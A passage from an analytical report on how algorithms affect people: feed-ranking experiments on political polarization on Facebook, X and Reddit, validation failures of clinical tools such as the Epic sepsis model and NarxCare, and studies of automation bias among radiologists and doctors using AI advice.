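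Other researchers give more weight to what viewers already want. Munger and Phillips, also cited in Whittaker and colleagues' review, compare the theory of radicalisation by algorithm to the discredited idea that mass media inject opinions into a passive public. They prefer an explanation based on supply and demand, in which YouTube makes extremist videos easy to publish and an audience for them already exists. Efstratiou and colleagues cite similar evidence from Twitter, where simulated users who ignored the site's follow suggestions ended up with more uniform networks than those who accepted them.

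Interviews offer some evidence on the other side. Baugut and Neumann spoke to 44 radical Islamists, many of whom said they had begun with only a basic interest in the ideology and had then followed platforms' recommendations to propaganda. These people know what they watched, but they have a reason to blame the platform, and the researchers could not interview all those who saw the same recommendations and ignored them. Nobody can neatly divide responsibility between viewers and platforms, because recommendations depend partly on what viewers have chosen before, and the ranking experiments on Reddit showed that an item's position on the page affects whether people choose it.

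### Experiments on attitudes

Most experiments on political attitudes measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards people in the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate a party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the largest early experiments, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and others removed reshared posts or reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes. The changes did alter what people saw, so the experiments are good evidence that greater or lesser exposure does not automatically change opinions.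 They are weaker evidence that the algorithms had never had any effect, because participants had already been using ranked feeds.

A narrower intervention did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts on eight characteristics, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them. The study lasted ten days, and the intervention ran for seven of them.

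People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could be anything from almost zero to four degrees. Participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference was gone in the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts.

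Stray and colleagues tested whether anything like this would last. They recruited 9,386 people and altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else received one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of them also moved insulting posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, a fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, and a fifth added articles from credible news organisations.

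Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the population by about one percentile. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found significant changes in three of the ten outcomes they had registered in advance, but none in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences.

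The effect is small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the ordinary ranking there. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made such a change itself, because the people who write posts would adapt to it. That is plausible, given how political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 change, but the experiment could not test it.

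These two studies show that whoever controls a ranking can make users slightly more or less hostile by choosing which posts to favour. Neither compares a platform's own ranking with an unranked feed, so they don't show whether the platform's ordinary ranking had already been changing opinions.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

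About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on (among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed) and one on turning it off (among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed). In each, the researchers compared people who had to switch with people who kept their feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

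| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9* |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8* |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2* |

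\* Not statistically significant.

Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, or about five percentiles for someone in the middle. In the second experiment, turning it off moved opinions by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. That experiment had three times as many people as the first, so its result is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the first shift.

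Differences between the feeds help explain the direction of the shift. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in the average feed, and entertainment gained slightly more than conservative politics did.

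To explain the asymmetry, the researchers looked at whom people followed. Someone who turns the algorithm on starts to see posts by activists she doesn't follow. If she likes the posts, she follows some of the activists, and their posts then appear in her chronological feed too. She still follows them after she turns the algorithm off, so she keeps seeing many of the same people and has little reason to change her mind back.

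The data fit each of these steps. People who turned the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who did not. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who turned it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The same process could explain why the Meta experiments found no political effects, because those researchers tested only the effect of switching ranked feeds off.

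But parts of this explanation depend on few people. The researchers could see which accounts 556 of the participants in the first experiment followed, and in that group the 3.7-percentage-point difference in following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to follow activists, so they can't show that following activists caused the change in opinion.

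Another difficulty is that the small group who started on the chronological feed had chosen to leave X's default, the algorithmic feed. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and to have been to college, and used X more often for serious news. The result held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but it could still reflect traits they did not measure. A strong desire for control, for example, might lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithmic one. Switching the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people would have tested the explanation better. The typical user had already been on the algorithmic feed for some time before the study, and how much it had changed their opinions is unknown.

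Turning the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues think these attitudes may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Participants seem to have become more conservative on particular issues without changing parties. These changes appear to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

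Four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the research rigorous, but mainly questioned how widely its findings apply. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, warned against extending the result to other networks and noted that a seven-week study shows little about the effects of years of use. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said that X's algorithm changes constantly and might have different effects today. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thought the political shift was probably a by-product of ranking for engagement, since the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative. His explanation fits Efstratiou and colleagues' analysis of the accounts that gained visibility on Twitter a few months earlier.

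X's users had more formal control than most people whose reading an algorithm selects, because they could turn the algorithm off. The experiment suggests that this control was less effective than it appeared. Turning the algorithm off restored the order of the posts but kept the list of followed accounts, which the algorithm had helped to assemble. Users could still have removed accounts from the list, but they would first have had to notice that it had changed in a particular direction. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use personal profiling. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, this option will help new users more than those who have spent years on the default feed.

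### Effects on the whole debate

All these experiments changed individual people's feeds while almost everyone around them kept the usual ranking. If a whole country changed feeds at once, politicians and newspapers would reach different audiences, and a survey of individual attitudes might not detect the difference. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate such effects with a simulation. They modelled which posts by Italian politicians and news outlets people saw on Twitter and which they retweeted, and fitted the model to data from 2018 to 2022.

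When the researchers simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users retweeted somewhat less but spread their attention over more politicians and outlets. The audiences of different groups also overlapped more. This happened in every month they simulated. Teaching users to recognise misinformation, or prompting them to think about accuracy, barely changed how separate the audiences were.

These results come from a model that makes audiences look more separate than they were, and in which people never retweet anyone they did not retweet the month before. The results also partly conflict with Efstratiou and colleagues' data, in which people on the same political side had more in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones. The two studies agree that chronological feeds spread attention more widely. They may both be right about whether those feeds bring the two sides closer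 together, because one study simulated retweets in Italy and the other recorded what a few hundred Americans saw. Pisani and colleagues also looked for a change that a company might accept more readily. They found a ranking that increased retweeting while still widening attention and reducing separation, though these last two effects were about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed.

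## Unverified accuracy: clinical algorithms trusted before they were tested

Predictions about patients are easier to check than a feed's recommendations, because a hospital can usually find out what happened to the patient. If software puts a woman at high risk of sepsis, her records will show within days whether doctors found it. Local validation does this systematically, testing a system's accuracy in the place where staff use it and on the patients there. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without local validation.

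Skipping the check matters because a model that is accurate in one hospital may not be accurate in the next. *Transforming sepsis management* attributes the uneven results of such models to differences in patients, medical practice and data quality. Practice matters because a model learns partly from what staff do. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them, the order itself is a sign of illness there, but not at a hospital that runs the test on everyone.

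The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common the illness is, even if the software performs identically everywhere. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 60 of them and 90 others, so 40% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 do, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% of its alerts are right. Nurses at the second hospital would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

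### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing, and federal agencies judge American hospitals on their sepsis rates, so hospitals have two reasons to want a reliable early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic did not disclose the formula.

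Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point is no use.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

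In their data, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

share of sepsis cases caught (sensitivity) = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

chance that an alert is right = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from just under 7%, the average for all stays, to 12%. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021), the editorial by Habib, Lin and Grant that accompanied the study, reports that when the model gave no alert, it was right 95% of the time. Assuming that no patient ever had sepsis would have been right 93% of the time.

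Even the 843 cases overstate the benefit, since doctors treated most of these patients promptly anyway. Wong and colleagues report that the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the software might have sped up.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from two choices in how Epic developed the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains them in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was thus learning to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. This proxy has the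 same kind of flaw as predicting cost in place of need.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and determine when it began. His assessment is generous and fair, but the Michigan definition is closer to what a hospital needs, because a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection and does not need an alert about it.

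The original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. An early warning would help most before a patient with sepsis has received treatment or medical tests. When researchers later limited the model to data from that period, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

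Results also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once. Across the outside evaluations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the best figure Epic had claimed. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the hospitals and definitions it used, even though they overstated how well the model worked at some others.

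### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs, instead of the earlier definition based on billing codes. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using their own past patients' records.

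In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues evaluated the tool across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's alarm at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
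| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site and on every measure. In the same hospitals, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct warnings typically came one to seven hours before the doctors acted.

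The third row of the table supports local validation. If Michigan had used Emory's alarm setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than the 60% of cases it caught at 14, and staff would have seen no sign on the screen that the setting was wrong. The last row shows a different local problem. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals produce one faster than others. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures.

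Staff still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The test is also partly circular. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. An alert that leads a doctor to do both is therefore more likely to be counted as correct, and a patient whose sepsis is never treated does not count as a missed case. The sepsis rate did not rise at any site after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this circularity did not inflate the results much. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

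Epic says that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan results. Some of those may have tested the old model and found that it worked tolerably. The hospitals had formal control throughout, because they could switch the model off. They could also have tested it without knowing the formula, since the Michigan team needed only the scores and the patients' records. Singh has called for more regulation of such software, and for open models that outsiders can test easily and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

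### Watson for Oncology

Outsiders could eventually compare the Epic model's claimed accuracy with its measured accuracy. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was harder to judge because of how IBM built it. In 2011, after the Watson computer beat the champion Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?* that Watson's leading scientist was giving warnings inside the company at the time.

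Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* explains that the system's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Many people would have assumed that it found the best treatments by studying the outcomes of many patients. Relying on trainers is not a fault in itself, since a hospital without a cancer specialist might gladly take a specialist's advice through a computer. But a doctor who compared the system's advice with her own would learn only whether she agreed with the trainers. Someone would have to follow the patients who received the advice to find out whether it was good.

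IBM executives replied that the product was at an early stage but improving quickly, and would soon cover 12 cancers that make up 80% of the world's cases. They also said it saved doctors time and had reassured some patients. None of this is evidence that the recommendations were right. By 2021, according to Lohr, Watson had neither transformed industries nor made IBM as much money as it expected, and the company had settled for more modest aims.

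To support its claim that medical algorithms have misdiagnosed American patients, the UK government cites an article about Watson in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Strickland's *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019). According to its subheading, doctors are still waiting for the promised revolution, so the article's main criticism is that Watson did not provide the expected help. Watson for Oncology also advised on treating cancers that doctors had already diagnosed, so even a dangerous recommendation from it would not have been a misdiagnosis. The 2021 study of the Epic model would have been better evidence, because it counted 1,709 cases of sepsis that the software had failed to flag.

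### NarxCare and access to painkillers

Unlike the hospitals that bought the sepsis model, many American doctors have had little choice about NarxCare. States keep registers of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and most require doctors and pharmacists to check the register when prescribing or dispensing these drugs, or risk losing their licences. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns a patient's entries into three-digit scores. Three scores summarise her use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. A fourth, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999 and estimates her risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

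Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her and gave her opioids. On the fourth day a staff member mentioned the high scores in her chart, told her she would get no more opioids, and discharged her while she was still in pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient in a letter citing a NarxCare report.

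Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. She had two sick dogs, and the register listed their opioids and sedatives under her name, so she appeared to be collecting drugs from many prescribers. Appriss said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. When the article appeared, Kathryn was still trying to clear her record.

Others describe similar treatment. Elizabeth Amirault, who was awaiting a hip replacement in Indiana, told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner had refused her narcotics because her score was too high (*Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*). A later article in the AI Incident Database describes a patient whose pharmacies repeatedly rejected his prescription for addiction medication, the only kind of treatment known to reduce the risk of overdose. These individual accounts can't show how often a score changes a decision.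 The letter to Kathryn is stronger evidence than most because in it a doctor's office gave the score's source as the reason.

A doctor may defer to the score and refuse a patient she believes, because refusing is safer for her. Authorities also monitor how much doctors prescribe, and some doctors have faced prosecution. The physician Stefan Kertesz told Wired that the scoring makes the sickest patients look like the greatest liability, since seriously ill people often use several doctors and pharmacies. One study found that 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged for "doctor shopping" had cancer.

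Refusing a patient opioids can be dangerous. Among people on long-term opioids, those whose doctors stop the drugs without providing effective alternative care have nearly three times the risk of dying from an overdose. Some of this difference could arise because doctors stop the drugs for patients already at greater risk. But if stopping causes even part of it, a false alarm from the score can lead to an overdose death, which the score is meant to prevent.

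The company answers that only a doctor can decide on treatment and that its scores should never replace her judgment. But McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* that its documents have been inconsistent on this point. Marketing material presents the Overdose Risk Score as a way to raise awareness, not as a basis for clinical decisions, while user guides recommend specific actions for different ranges of the score.

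Appriss also gave conflicting accounts of what goes into the score. It said in its promotional material that the model might use medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. When Wired asked, it said that no state had chosen to add such sources and that every score came from the prescription registers alone.

### What is known about the opioid score's accuracy

McElfresh and colleagues distinguish technical validation, which tests whether predictions are accurate, from clinical validation, which tests whether using them has the intended effect on patients and doctors. They found three public technical validation studies of the Overdose Risk Score, on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In these studies the score was somewhat predictive, about as good as counting warning signs. They found no clinical validation of the score, although 44 of the country's 54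 prescription-monitoring programmes reportedly used NarxCare. The separate narcotics score has some support from a peer-reviewed study, quoted by KFF Health News, that described it as potentially useful for initial screening.

The company's technical documentation, published in September 2023, describes a simple statistical model trained on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 patients who had not. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from the documentation with two large sets of records, one from California's register and one from insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 75%, meaning that 75% of flagged patients go on to have the predicted outcome. The rebuilt models had a precision of between 1% and 32%, even after the researchers added information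 about patients' neighbourhoods and tried more elaborate methods.

The attempt shows that outsiders cannot reproduce the claimed accuracy from what the company has published, so they cannot tell a doctor in California whether to trust the score. The company's figure could still be correct. The researchers had to predict different outcomes, such as whether a patient later received medication for addiction, and precision falls when an outcome is rarer. Only about 1% of patients in the Californian records had the outcome, so a precision of 1% there is no better than flagging patients at random. The company may also use inputs or methods that it has not described.

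The Veterans Health Administration, the federal health service for former soldiers, has its own tool, STORM. Its developers tested the model's predictions on 1,135,601 patients, nearly everyone to whom the service had prescribed an opioid in 2010. They specified that staff should review the cases of patients with high scores, and researchers then ran randomised evaluations of the effect on patients. STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white, and by 2023 its developers had updated it only once. They found these disparities by checking for them, whereas no one has published a comparable analysis of NarxCare.

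The UK government cited Wired's article for its statement that medical algorithms recommend incorrect prescriptions. But in the article, NarxCare gave Kathryn a risk score, and people then withheld a drug she had been receiving; it did not prescribe the wrong one. It would be accurate to say that some American patients lost access to pain treatment after doctors relied on a risk score that no one had adequately tested. This is arguably a better example of ceding control than the government's, because the doctors still signed every prescription.

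### American rules on testing

American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate some medical software as a device. Software that supports a clinician's decision can be exempt if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Wang and colleagues argue that NarxCare should not qualify for this exemption, because its formula is secret and because the FDA's own guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device. Even so, NarxCare has been sold without prior FDA review. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a research group, asked the FDA to take it off the market. The agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, as Pain News Network reports in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, so the question of NarxCare's accuracy remained unresolved.

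Trade secrecy need not prevent a proper review. When the FDA cleared the Apple Watch to detect irregular heart rhythms in 2018, Apple supplied large clinical studies and reported how well the device worked for different groups of people, so the agency could judge the evidence without examining the software's inner workings. Federal policy has since moved towards faster adoption. An executive order in January 2025 required agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation, although the government's later action plan also proposes testing medical AI in real clinics.

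McElfresh and colleagues concluded in 2023 that American hospitals could not assume anyone had validated the decision software they were buying. Duke, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin have set up their own procedures for checking it. Hospitals would need such procedures even under a strict regulator, because they can't know from national approval how a model will perform on their own wards. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used the same product and adjusted it to their own patients, yet the share of correct alerts was twice as high in Oregon as in Michigan.

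## Automation bias and loss of skill

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients shows how often it is right there, but not what doctors will do when it is wrong. A hospital that leaves the final decision to a doctor relies on the doctor to catch the model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag, makes the doctor less likely to catch them.

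Psychologists call these errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she gives a patient blood thinners because a computer misread his heart tracing. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a study in which volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. People who had the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

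Doctors make such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of cases in which computer readings wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### When following the machine is reasonable

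Someone who usually follows a machine may be right to trust it. Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and a machine is right in 90. Suppose their errors are also independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong when the machine is right as when it is wrong.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
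| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases on her own, and a machine is right in 90. If she always follows the machine, her patients are better off, but she catches none of its 10 errors. On her own, she would have judged about 8 of those 10 cases correctly.

Catching those 8 without losing anything elsewhere is difficult. If every case has a yes-or-no answer, she and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them. When she knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should side with the machine. Let c be the share of the 8 machine errors that she corrects, and f the share of the 18 correct answers that she wrongly overrules. Then

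correct decisions = 90 + 8c − 18f

Suppose that, in the cases where she and the machine disagree, she corrects half of its 8 errors (c = 1/2) but overrules a third of its 18 correct answers (f = 1/3). She then gets 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 cases right, two fewer than if she had always accepted its answer. She does better than the machine only if c is more than 2.25 times f. Justified trust means relying on the machine as far as its record and the evidence in the case warrant. Trust becomes automation bias when she can see the tumour and still accepts the machine's all-clear, or when she stops looking.

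Some writers conclude that the doctor should step aside. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms the two together. The example above supports this as long as the machine's accuracy stays at 90. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the machine's accuracy falls to 70, a clinician who always follows it also falls to 70, below what she could do alone. Since she never disagrees with the machine, she cannot tell from her own work that it has got worse. Her independent judgement is therefore worth keeping as a way to notice such a fall, a benefit that average accuracy does not measure. It may be worth less than the example suggests, though, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for both, so she might be right in fewer than 8 of the 10 cases the machine gets wrong.

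### Aversion and appreciation

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether their bonuses would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

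Algorithm appreciation is relying more on advice because it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice, such as an estimate of a stranger's weight, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. Participants generally moved their own estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

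These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Someone may trust a new tool too readily, then trust it too little after one obvious mistake. Algorithm appreciation also differs from automation bias, because it is sensible to give more weight to a source that is better.

Some automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. However, a popular program can repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while an expert usually misleads only the colleagues who ask for advice.

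### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects against automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

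| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced readers were less confident in their ratings and more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In practice, that error would bring healthy women back for further tests.

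Because the table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, part of each gap comes from the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. The fake system was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead expert readers, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

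*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, both with and without AI. In some scans the software had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The effect on inexperienced readers is large, but thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune.

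Errors of omission are harder to study because the software gives no advice that researchers could see a reader follow. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Among the cancers that the software missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the software. The researchers deliberately included unusually many cases that the software got wrong, so the overall harm in a real clinic would be much smaller. But the result suggests that when the software misses a woman's cancer, having a radiologist also check protects her less than people might expect.

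### Doctors and wrong advice from a language model

A mark on an image at least shows a radiologist where to look. Checking a language model's diagnosis and the reasons it gives may take as much thought as making the diagnosis. In a trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who had learned about a model's weaknesses and could choose whether to consult it would catch its errors.

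The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional medical references. Three doctors who did not know which advice each participant had received then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

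*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The group with flawed advice had sound advice on half of its cases, so these averages probably understate how much worse doctors did on the cases with errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

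The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so its result does not show that the training was useless. It also had no doctors working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare AI advice with no advice. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below its unaided level.

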